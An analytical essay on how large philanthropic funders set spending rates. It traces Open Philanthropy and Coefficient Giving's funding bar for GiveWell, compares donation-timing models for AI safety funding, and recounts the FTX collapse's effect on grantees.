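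The best strategy in the simulation was to spend 8% to 10% of remaining assets each year. To apply this, the staff would set the bar so that funding the coming year's opportunities above it would use 8% to 10% of the assets. The percentage applied only to money that Open Philanthropy planned to spend on work like that of GiveWell's recommended charities.

The simulation's 9% rate is much faster than the payout formula's 5.5%, although both assume a horizon of about fifty years. The formula treats a grant in year forty as being as useful as one today. In the simulation, opportunities tend to get worse as the world gets better, so the best schedule spends more early on. Spending 9% of remaining assets each year at a 5% return leaves about two-thirds of the capital after ten years, close to what the 20-year plan leaves.

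Open Philanthropy had given an earlier version of the result in the November 2021 post, with a best spending rate of about 9% a year. It also said the dollar amount spent should peak early and then decline, though its staff suspected this might be a flaw in the model. They expected the bar to fall by about 4% a year, mostly because of investment returns.

Open Philanthropy also published its assumption about diminishing returns. In the model, the value of the last dollar falls by a fixed percentage each time total spending doubles. If S is total spending, the value of the last dollar is proportional to S^−η, where η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. For GiveWell's recommendations, the staff set η at 0.375, so doubling the spending makes the last dollar 23% less valuable. For research and advocacy, they thought returns were closer to logarithmic, where η is 1 and doubling the spending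 halves the value of the last dollar.

Outsiders can't check much more than this. The 2021 post said that staff were "still hoping to share that analysis and code", and the 2022 post said that they hoped to publish the exercise within a year. On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy still planned to publish anything. The later announcements about GiveWell funding don't include the code, the probabilities in the simulation, or the amount of capital to which the 8% to 10% applies. If the $350 million for GiveWell in 2022 had exactly matched that rate and been the only spending it covered, the capital would have been between $3.5 billion and $4.4 billion.

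It is therefore hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy spent at the rate it had calculated. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, guesses that its past rate was 2% to 5% and gives it about a 20% chance of meeting the new target. The post is about what happens when small donors pay for something that a large funder would otherwise have paid for. The large funder keeps its money for later, and if AGI arrives first, that money may never do any good. With a 50% chance of AGI by 2039, the post calculates that a gift to GiveWell's top charities is worth only 55% of what the donor thinks. The calculation assumes that AGI changes everything at once, but a commenter pointed out that many forecasters expect slower change. Even so, it shows that the arrival of AGI can matter for a global health budget, and Open Philanthropy did not mention AGI among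 the factors in its simulation.

### From $500 million to $350 million

Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2020. In November 2021, Berger announced $300 million for that year and tentative plans for $500 million in each of the next two. His reasons for the increase included the new modelling, which had contributed to the lower bar, and the fact that GiveWell had found far more good programmes than the year before.

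By July 2022, the assets had fallen about 40% since the end of 2021. Berger and Favaloro explained that a fall like this should affect GiveWell more than other grantees. A charity that distributes bed nets might spend its first $10 million at 1,100x and its next $10 million at 1,000x, since it can do much the same work in another district. A group that researches malaria treatments might spend its first $10 million at 2,000x and its next $10 million at 500x, because it soon runs out of suitable scientists to hire. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, a funder drops the second bed-net grant but leaves its research funding unchanged.

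On that reasoning, a 40% fall in assets should have reduced the planned $500 million to less than $300 million. But GiveWell was on course to find at least $600 million of opportunities at least eight times as good as cash transfers, up from the roughly $430 million Open Philanthropy had predicted. With both changes included, the model gave a bar of 1,100x to 1,200x and an allocation of $250 million to $450 million. Open Philanthropy chose $350 million, the middle of the range.

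The range is wide because mistakes of this size do little harm. Open Philanthropy estimated that giving GiveWell $100 million too much or too little would do about as much harm as wasting $5 million. If the split is roughly right, the last dollar does almost the same good wherever it goes. Misplacing money widens the difference in value between the last dollar in each place, and the loss is the misplaced amount times half that difference. The estimate therefore implies that misplacing $100 million creates a difference of about 10%.

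The change of plan cost GiveWell more. In July it expected to raise $500 million to $600 million in 2022, less than it had forecast earlier, and it attributed the drop mainly to Open Philanthropy's revision. A paper for its board shows that it planned to raise its own bar from 6x to about 10x and make fewer grants than expected. Berger felt partly responsible for the shortfall. He thought that announcing the $500 million had led some other donors to hold back, and that he and his colleagues should have stressed more that the plan was tentative.

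### The bar doubles and then halves

In October 2023, Berger and Oehlsen announced that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar to slightly over 2,000x and would give $300 million over three years to GiveWell's recommendations. That brought yearly giving back to its 2020 level of $100 million. They gave three reasons for the higher bar: assets were down about a third since the end of 2021, a larger share of future spending would go to global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy had found grants with higher returns in new programmes such as South Asian air quality.

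The fall in assets can't explain much of the increase since July 2022. The bar of 1,100x to 1,200x already reflected a 40% fall at that time, and by October 2023 assets were down only a third. Most of the later increase must have come from the shift toward catastrophic risks, which include AI, and from the new programmes. It could also reflect caution after two volatile years, since Berger and Oehlsen said they wanted to keep their options open. They did not mention the simulation or its 8% to 10% figure.

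Open Philanthropy also did not apply the higher bar strictly to every grant. Berger and Oehlsen said that GiveWell came much closer to ranking grants and funding them from the top, while Open Philanthropy gave each programme a yearly budget and deferred a good deal to its staff. About 75% of the spending it projected for its own global health and wellbeing programmes in 2024 came from budgets it had promised in earlier years. Berger and Oehlsen expected the bar to matter most in deciding whether to start a new programme, and expected some grants to fall below it.

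Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports a small move in the other direction. Good Ventures' assets had risen about 50% since the end of 2023 and it wanted to give faster, but Coefficient lowered its bar only from about 2,100x to 2,000x, partly because it kept finding good grants in new areas. It made a larger change to how it converted GiveWell's units into its own. Researchers from the two organisations had again assessed samples of each other's grants, and GiveWell's staff were much more sceptical of Coefficient's policy and research grants than Coefficient's staff were. Coefficient weighted both views equally and corrected its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from health, which together made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. A bar of 2,000x now equalled 9x on GiveWell's scale, compared with about 13x under the old conversion.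 GiveWell received $175 million for 2026, though it had not expected the support to continue past 2025.

Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised that amount to $1 billion and halved its bar to about 1,000x. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and gives three reasons for spending faster, in order of importance.

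The main reason was that Coefficient expected much more money for global health in the future, from Good Ventures and from other donors. Its modelling "generally suggests" that funders achieve the most when total funding is smooth over time. Suppose donors will soon give three times as much as they do now. With an η of 0.375, the last dollar spent today does about 1.5 times as much good as the last dollar spent then. At a return of 7%, a saved dollar takes six years to grow 1.5-fold, so a donor who expects the new money sooner than that should spend now. Coefficient added that charities need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums. It did not say whether it had used the same model as in 2022, or what spending rate the model gave.

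Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks the expected money into three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that will go to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy directed to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient did not name the assets, but stakes in AI companies would fit the description.

The second reason was the rapid progress of AI. If AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that far fewer people need this kind of help, and money saved to provide it later would do much less good. Coefficient Giving called this factor secondary and said that Berger and a colleague had different AI timelines.

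Third, Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster. Coefficient said it now deferred more to this wish because it expected more money later.

| Date of decision | Bar | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $300 million for 2021, with $500 million a year planned for 2022 and 2023 |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $350 million for 2022 |
| October 2023 | just over 2,000x | $300 million over three years |
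| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $1 billion for 2026, replacing the $175 million |

The allocations changed far more than the bar did, and the published η explains why. When η is 0.375, halving the bar multiplies the amount worth spending by 2^(1/0.375), or about 6.3. That would raise $175 million to $1.1 billion, close to the $1 billion that Coefficient committed. By the same formula, raising the bar from 1,150x to between 2,000x and 2,100x should have cut the $350 million of 2022 to $70 million or $80 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave $100 million a year, partly to make the transition easier for GiveWell. These matches are closer than the method would lead one to expect, since the curve describes all donors' money for GiveWell's recommendations and takes no account of new opportunities. Still, a small error in the bar clearly causes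 a large error in the allocation.

GiveWell also had to be able to use the money. It had doubled its research staff to 79 in two years and lowered its bar from 8x to 6x earlier in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026). It expected its grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025. Its 6x is about 1,300x in Coefficient's units, so GiveWell's bar was still somewhat above Coefficient's. Coefficient said that if the gap remained, it might raise its bar or give GiveWell more.

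### Why the method suits global health better than AI safety

Ranking grants requires a common measure of what they achieve. Global health has a rough one, because researchers can count deaths and estimate how many bed nets prevent. An AI safety grant might slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe or do nothing, and nobody has a trial that could show which. Open Philanthropy excluded the far future from its unified framework in 2021, preferring to divide money among several moral outlooks rather than measure everything on one scale.

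There is also a limit to how much good a large global health opportunity can do. In 2021, about five million children under five died, and Open Philanthropy calculated that preventing all such deaths at GiveWell's level of cost-effectiveness would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year. More than $3 billion a year of grants ten times as cost-effective would therefore have to do about as much good as ending child mortality. A simulation can use this to limit its assumptions about what future research might discover. The value of future AI safety grants has no comparable limit, and it could also drop to zero if AGI arrives before the donor can make them.

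Returns also diminish more slowly in global health. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving made a single $212 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about 60% of the $351 million it gave to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025. AI safety grants mostly pay for people, who are hard to find quickly, so getting one year's spending badly wrong would do more harm in AI safety than with bed nets.

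Coefficient's choices also change the field of AI safety. GiveWell had raised $307 million for 2024 from other donors, so it could pay for many of its best programmes without Coefficient. But most of the money in AI safety is Coefficient's, so a simulation would have to include how this year's grants affect later opportunities.

Finally, a model for AI safety depends heavily on when the user assumes AGI will arrive, which could be in a few years or much later. Child mortality declines over decades, so moderate errors about its trend change the best spending rate only a little. Cook and Corlouer recommended that funders spend at least 5% of their capital on AI safety each year, and as much as 35% under some assumptions.

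## What the published timing models recommend

Three published models calculate a spending rate from assumptions about returns, risk and AGI. For a donor who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving within about ten years, the recommended rates range from 5% to 35% a year. Much of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about the value of money left over after AGI and how easily a donor can make up later for spending slowly now.

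### Trammell's patient donor

Phil Trammell's model, which MacAskill cited in a footnote, starts from a savings problem that the mathematician Frank Ramsey solved in 1928. A donor's capital earns a return r each year. The donor cares equally about people at all dates but discounts the future at a yearly rate d, because the money may become useless before anyone spends it. A third input, e, measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish, like the η in Open Philanthropy's model.

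On the best schedule, the donor can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to the next. A dollar kept for a year earns r but runs the risk d, for a net gain of r − d. If that gain is positive, spending has to rise over time until the falling value of the last dollar cancels it. Each 1% rise in spending lowers that value by about e%, so spending has to grow by (r − d)/e a year. Capital must grow at the same rate to support it, which leaves r − (r − d)/e to spend. Rearranged, the best spending rate is:

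(d + (e − 1)r) / e

When e is 1, the return cancels out and the best spending rate is d. Trammell gave this as a rule of thumb in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). His example was a discount rate of 1%, which means spending 1% of capital a year. At a 5% return, a donor with $10 billion would grant $100 million in the first year, and both the capital and the grants would double about every 18 years.

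The table shows the best rate for other values of e, still at a 5% return.

| Diminishing returns (e) | Discount rate of 1% | Discount rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | never spend | 12.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 3% | 7.5% |

The formula gives a negative number in the top left cell, which means the donor can always do better by waiting another year. A patient donor therefore needs a good estimate of e, while a donor who puts the yearly risk at 10% should spend quickly in all three cases.

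Trammell's discount rate covers human extinction, seizure of the fund, and value drift, which is a change in the goals of the people who control the fund. After a brief look at foundations from the past thousand years, he very tentatively estimated the combined risk of seizure and drift at 0.5% a year for foundations designed to last. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he also counts expected future donations as capital, so a donor with a large future income should spend a bigger share of their current money. He guessed that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets, five times the rate in his example.

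The formula applies to a donor who controls all the money in a field. Trammell (2020) found that a patient donor who shares a field with less patient ones often does best to invest everything until rich enough to set the whole field's spending schedule. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, showed that in the simplest cases the less patient donors pay for everything early on and the patient ones pay for everything later.

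Suppose a patient donor has $100 million and thinks the field should spend 2% of its total capital a year. The only other donor has $900 million and spends 8% a year, or $72 million. The patient donor would prefer a total of $20 million but can't make the other donor slow down, so it does best by giving nothing. At a 5% return, the patient donor starts to give after about forty years, when the other donor's grants fall below 2% of the combined capital. This assumes the other donor doesn't react. In Trammell's model, the less patient donor has a "first-mover advantage" and can spend even faster, knowing that the patient donor will pay for later work.

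Trammell himself guessed at longer waits. He told a reader that a perfectly patient donor in a narrow field with one typical, equally rich partner might wait about fifty years. He said a donor who wanted to raise human consumption in general might wait a thousand years and would probably never get to spend anything, though he thought this policy would still do the most good in expectation.

This gives an AI safety donor little reason to wait. The patient donor in the example gives nothing for forty years, so the plan works only if safety grants are still useful after that, which most AI safety funders doubt.

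### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge opened its Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021 with $1 million, after nearly two years of preparation (*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, 2021). Trammell's research inspired the work behind the fund, and he sits on its management committee.

The fund now has about $3.25 million invested, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. It planned to start with a low-cost global share index fund. Until an extraordinary opportunity appears, it limits its grants to less than 1% of its capital a year. It will become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. The ten-year limit will probably come first, because reaching $100 million would take about fifty years at a 7% return with no new donations.

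Its last three grants were $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The 2025 grant went to METR, a nonprofit that measures how fast AI abilities are advancing, partly to inform decisions about timing. That grant was 0.17% of the fund's current capital, far below the 1% in Trammell's single-donor example but close to the zero that his later work recommends for a small patient donor among impatient ones.

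The fund is too small and too young to test the idea. AI safety funders give away an amount equal to the fund's entire capital about every two days, according to the *Bulletin*'s figures for 2025.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* questions whether such a fund helps anyone. If a donor gives $10 billion in cash to poor people and they invest it at 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion by 2126. A donor who invested the money for them would do no better, and recipients who spend it sooner presumably have good reasons. This is a fair objection to saving for people who could save for themselves, but it matters less for AI safety, because most of the people who stand to benefit haven't been born. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for waiting in global health, concedes that there is no simple model or evidence of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over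 time.

### Dickens's model of AI timelines

Michael Dickens, who has written several essays on when to give, asked whether short AI timelines are a reason to spend faster. In his model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough. If the donors have paid for enough by the time it arrives, humanity survives and they spend their remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies.

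The donors choose the schedule that gives the highest total, over all decades, of:

(chance that AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance that the research so far is enough) × log(money left)

A dollar spent on research raises the second term and lowers the third. Dickens modeled both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed with log-normal distributions, which allow for values many times the median.

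The best plan is to save everything while AGI is very unlikely, spend about 30% of capital per decade (3% a year) once the median forecast for AGI is within a few decades, and slow down if that date passes without AGI. With a median of 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, donors spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, they spend only 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

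The 5% ceiling depends heavily on how much value the model gives to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it none, and the donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade, sometimes all of it. He changed this because he thought it made the problem trivial, since donors who can spend money on only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it.

But with a logarithm, the model's recommendation can depend on the unit of money. Suppose a donor has $1 billion and considers spending half on research. If the model counts money in millions of dollars, the logarithm falls from 6.9 to 6.2, and the research has to raise the chance of survival by about 11% of its current level to be worthwhile. If it counts in dollars, the logarithm falls from 20.7 to 20.0, and a rise of 3.5% is enough. The unit matters because the model gives extinction a value of zero, the same value as survival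 with exactly one unit of money left.

A longtermist would probably also reject the idea that the value of survival depends on how much money the donors have left, because longtermists value survival mainly for the sake of everyone who could live afterwards. If survival is worth much more than the leftover money, the best rate is higher than 5%. Dickens called his model a toy and guessed that longtermists were more likely than not spending below the best rate.

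### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

Cook and Corlouer published a much more detailed model on 24 October 2022. In it, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to make success with AGI as likely as possible. The funder divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is control over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or laws.

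With their main inputs, three equations give the yearly change in money (M), research (R) and influence (I), where a is yearly spending on research and b is yearly spending on influence:

Change in M = rM − a − b

Change in R = a^0.3 − 0.03R

Change in I = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The exponents, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, set how quickly returns diminish. Doubling spending on each produces 23% more new research and 15% more new influence. These exponents describe total output, while Trammell's e describes the value of the last dollar, so 0.3 here corresponds to an e of 0.7.

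In Cook and Corlouer's model, research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence fades at 25% a year because new companies and people keep entering the field, but a funder who already has influence finds it easier to gain more. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02 as competition grows.

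Research and influence combine into preparedness (S):

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

In this formula, each can partly replace the other. Preparedness determines the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment (Q):

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(S − S₀)))

On this S-shaped curve, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply around S₀, where it is 50%, and then levels off near 100%. k sets how steep the middle is. The success measure adds up the chance of success at each date, multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives then and discounted at 2% a year. The discount accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. It makes a success in 2100 worth 21% as much as one in 2022. One reader thought 2% was much too high for risks that exclude AI.

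On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved all add the same amount to the success measure. A computer searches for a schedule that meets this condition.

| Input | Main value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of unspent money now | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
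| Growth of unspent money eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |
| Exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The $4 billion is 15% of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted across effective altruism, rounded down. They based the 15% on Open Philanthropy's past grants, though their appendix lists Open Philanthropy's AI spending as both $157 million and $243.5 million. The 20% growth rate comes from the rise in that total from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022, which they calculated as 21% a year. Over seven years, the rise works out to 18% a year, or about 6% without Bankman-Fried's fortune.

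### What they recommend

The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement in the success measure over always spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, with a flatter curve for the harder cases.

| Difficulty | Median AGI 2030 | Median AGI 2040 | Median AGI 2050 |
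|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6% to 8% (5.85%) | 5% to 9% (1.55%) |

The two ranges in the bottom row are there because Cook and Corlouer give different numbers for those cases in different passages.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder who starts on the flat part and has only a few years must spend quickly to make much progress. If the same funder has decades, they can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part.

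The improvements are relative, so a 14.9% gain would raise the success measure from 0.276 to 0.317, or about four percentage points. Compared with a funder who spends each year's return, the gain is usually only 5% to 15%. A funder with a roughly sensible spending rate therefore loses fairly little by missing the best one, which is reassuring given how uncertain the inputs are.

In most cases, a funder with short timelines shouldn't save money in the hope that AGI comes late. Cook and Corlouer found an exception where the chance of success is tiny at first (0.1% in their example), research can largely replace influence, and the discount rate is only 0.5%. They also found a case where a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should still spend fast, because influence is essential and will soon cost much more.

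### Why a poorer funder should spend more slowly

Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting money and recalculated the best schedule each time.

| Starting money | Success measure |
|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 0.092 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 |

Halving the money from $4 billion to $2 billion lowers the measure by 31%, from 0.317 to 0.219, and also lowers the best spending rate. In the medium case, the funder starts with a 10% chance of success and needs 22 more units of preparedness to reach 50%. At that point, each unit adds 2.8 times as much to the chance of success as it does at the start. A rich funder can buy the 22 units within a few years. A poorer funder who tries may run out of money while each unit still adds little, and does better to invest first.

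An extra $2 billion still adds more to the measure for a poorer funder. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion adds 0.098, while going from $4 billion to $6 billion adds 0.069.

FTX's collapse, less than three weeks after the paper came out, wiped out about half of the capital behind the $4 billion estimate. Funds also grew much more slowly than 20%, and Cook and Corlouer had found that lower growth also calls for slower spending, though still faster than they thought funders were spending. In Trammell's formula with e below 1, lower growth calls for faster spending because it makes waiting less attractive. In Cook and Corlouer's more detailed model, that effect is probably outweighed because slow growth leaves the funder poorer. A funder following their model in late 2022 should therefore have lowered its planned spending rate, unless its AI timelines had become shorter. Cook said he hoped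 to publish an update with less money and shorter timelines, which push the recommended rate in opposite directions.

### Why the models disagree

For this comparison, the discount rate in Trammell's formula has to include the annual chance of AGI. A 50% chance of AGI within ten years is equivalent to about 7% a year, and a 50% chance within thirty years to about 2.3%. The table adds 2% for other risks and sets e at 1.

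| Median date of AGI | Trammell's formula | Dickens | Cook and Corlouer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 years away | 9% | 5% | 25% to 35% |
| About 30 years away | 4% | at most 3% | 5% to 15% |

The last two columns probably differ mainly because the models value leftover money differently. In Dickens's model, money still unspent after AGI has value to donors, while in Cook and Corlouer's it has none. Dickens's earlier draft also gave it no value, and it too produced much higher rates. The choice between the models therefore depends on what a donor would use the money for after AGI. A donor who also wants to fund global health or animal welfare has a reason to keep some, while one whose capital is only for AI safety does not.

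The models also differ on delay. Dickens assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately, so they lose nothing by saving for decades and then spending a lot at once. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending ten times as much in one year produces only twice as much research, which is more realistic because research groups grow slowly. Donors therefore do better to start early and spread their spending over many years. Their model also includes a rise in the cost of influence over time, which Dickens left out and which is another reason to start early.

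The recommendations are closer when Cook and Corlouer use a second model that counts spending differently. In this model, the funder has a general capacity that includes people, skills and trust as well as money, and uses some of it each year on direct work. The best plan uses at most about 3% of this capacity a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. But recruiting and training count as building capacity, so a donor could follow this advice and still make very large grants to training programmes.

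Dickens found something similar when a reader asked about people instead of money. If recruitment and training return 20% a year and AGI has a median date of 2050, his model puts everyone into building capacity until 2050. Cook and Corlouer's second model puts the heaviest direct work after the most likely date of AGI, which one of their readers found very strange. Cook and Corlouer had explained that the movement's capacity was growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling.

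### Weaknesses and replies

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs that a user can change. Cook chose the main values, which Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse, and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The computer search can find a good spending schedule but miss the best one. Some results are also hard to explain. For example, the model recommends faster spending both when research is easy to divide among many people and when it is very hard to divide.

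The modelers expected the model's biggest weakness to be that it mostly ignores research funded by others, such as work at universities. This is harmless if there is little such research, and if there is a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The omission is a problem when the amount is in between, especially for people with long timelines, because others then have longer to solve the problem of AI safety.

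The model also keeps diminishing returns constant, although grantmakers can start new projects now to have more good ones to fund later. It assumes that grants can't delay AGI. It also assumes that funders' money grows in proportion to what they already have, although much of the growth had come from new donors. Cook and Corlouer tried adding new donors in preliminary tests and doubted that it would change the advice much.

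Trammell thought the model was "largely on the right track" for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. Anyone who controls only part of it has to predict how other funders will respond, as in his own work. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal, so treating them as one funder is close enough. This seems reasonable for Coefficient Giving, which provides most of the money. A donor with 1% of it can barely change the total, and should instead look for good projects that Coefficient will miss.

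Trammell also found mistakes that, in his view, were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerns the "fire alarm", an optional feature that warns the funder when AGI is a known, short time away. Cook and Corlouer found that spending 10% of the money in the six months after such a warning raises the success measure by 36%, and spending 20% in a year raises it by 56%. They assumed that money does much less for research after the alarm, so they lowered the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05. If $500 million is entered in millions, this works as intended, because the result falls from 500^0.3 = 6.5 to 500^0.05 = 1.4. If it is entered in billions, the result rises from 0.5^0.3 = 0.81 to 0.5^0.05 = 0.97, so the money does more after the alarm. Cook answered that the main results have no fire alarm and that the model measures spending in millions, so the reversal doesn't happen.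 The main results are therefore unaffected, but the 36% and 56% still depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

Another reader thought that lowering the funding bar far enough to reach the recommended rates would clearly be a terrible idea, so something in the model had to be wrong. A commenter suggested that the problem was how the model handled diminishing returns, since extra spending always helps a little in the model but might achieve nothing or do harm in reality. The reader agreed, and thought that one such harm could be a reputation for extravagance, or that funders might have run out of projects worth funding. This is a serious problem for the highest rates, because 35% of $4 billion is $1.4 billion a year, more than twice what all the funders in the *Bulletin*'s list gave to AI safety in 2025.

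At a reader's suggestion, Cook also ran the model with many random combinations of inputs and added the results on 29 November 2022. The best single fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary. Even so, they are probably more useful to a funder than the main table, because a funder has to choose one rate without knowing which row or column applies.

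### Newer models of what society should spend

Two economic models from 2025 are about how a whole society should treat the risk of extinction, and neither gives donors a spending schedule. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even if that risk is only 1%, the low end of expert estimates, the planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year.

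That figure is the most the planner would pay for guaranteed safety, which nobody can provide. It supports the view that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but it can't help a donor with fixed capital choose between spending this year and next. If governments did spend anything like 10% of consumption, they would fund nearly all safety research, and a donor's own timing would matter very little.

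*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) examines how extinction risk affects the discount rate. When people accept that extinction is more likely and think they can't prevent it, they care less about later years and invest less in the future, which can make the danger worse. This is compatible with Trammell's formula, in which a higher risk leads to faster spending on safety. A society that discounts the future more spends more on its own consumption, but a donor who has already set money aside for safety can only spend it on safety, so the same change makes the grants come sooner. The paper suggests that society might stop neglecting the future if people became convinced that a particular measure, such as a pause in dangerous AI development or certain safety research, would lower the risk.

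## Resetting the funding bar after the FTX collapse

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy, whose own assets had been falling all year, was the obvious alternative for those grantees. It paused most new longtermist commitments for about seven weeks, then set a funding bar that only a little over half of its recent longtermist spending would have cleared.

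### Grants promised, part-paid and already spent

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, with a Future Fund grant of $158,000 to cover his fees and living costs. The money had not arrived by November. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January to find another source of funding. He could not find one and left the next day. Howcroft also found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each, and that the fund's grants for university projects totalled more than $13 million.

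A grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim in bankruptcy court for the unpaid money. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that such grantees would be unsecured creditors, who might receive nothing. People who had only applied for a grant or hoped for a renewal had no claim.

Grantees who had already received their money faced the risk that the bankruptcy estate might demand it back to repay FTX's creditors. American law allows two main kinds of clawback claim. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from about 11 August 2022. A fraudulent conveyance claim covers the two years before the filing and alleges that the debtor moved assets out of its creditors' reach. It is harder to prove and usually targets large or irregular payments, but it can be brought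 against an innocent recipient. The Future Fund was less than a year old, so the two-year period covered every grant it had made.

A grantee paid in instalments might therefore never receive the rest of its grant, and might also have to return what it had already received. Nobody knew how likely grantees were to have to return money. One reader of the counsel's post had spoken to lawyers who thought preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another replied that a demand letter costs almost nothing to send, so grantees might well receive one even if a lawsuit would fail. *Clawbacks*, a post from the same month, advised grantees not to spend FTX money for now. Anyone who followed that advice and had no other funds had to stop work that the Future Fund had already paid for.

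FTX soon announced a process for recipients to return money voluntarily. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned grantees to get a written release of claims in exchange, because the estate might otherwise pursue them for the same money again. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients to return its payments by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused.

Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of EA Funds, paid back $26,786,503, which *EV updates* describes as equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. *FTX Examiner Report* says that by May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Effective Ventures' payment was probably more than a third of that. The estate's lawyers had decided that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than they were worth, although many people with grants under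 $50,000 had received letters.

The FTX estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reported that grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A reader in New Zealand, where the limit is six years, was still waiting to be completely sure. Another had left a small grant unspent and then gave all of it to global health and poverty charities.

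### Two separate shocks

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, so the collapse affected it only through the projects that had lost a funder. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year relative to expectations a year earlier, which included grants the Future Fund had not yet promised. AI safety's direct loss was smaller, since only about 15% of the fund's early grants by value had gone to AI, but people planning new organisations had been counting on more.

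The other shock, a fall of almost half in Open Philanthropy's own assets, had mostly happened by July. That month it cut its planned funding for GiveWell but did not announce a similar cut to longtermist grants. Berger explained that longtermist spending had historically depended more on how many good opportunities staff could find than on how much money there was. Once there were more projects to choose from and half as much capital, money began to limit spending.

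### The pause

Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced on 10 November that the longtermist funding bar would have to rise. Besides the two shocks, he cited the growth of the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's already rising spending rate. He couldn't yet say how far the bar would rise, or whether the change would affect many projects or only a few.

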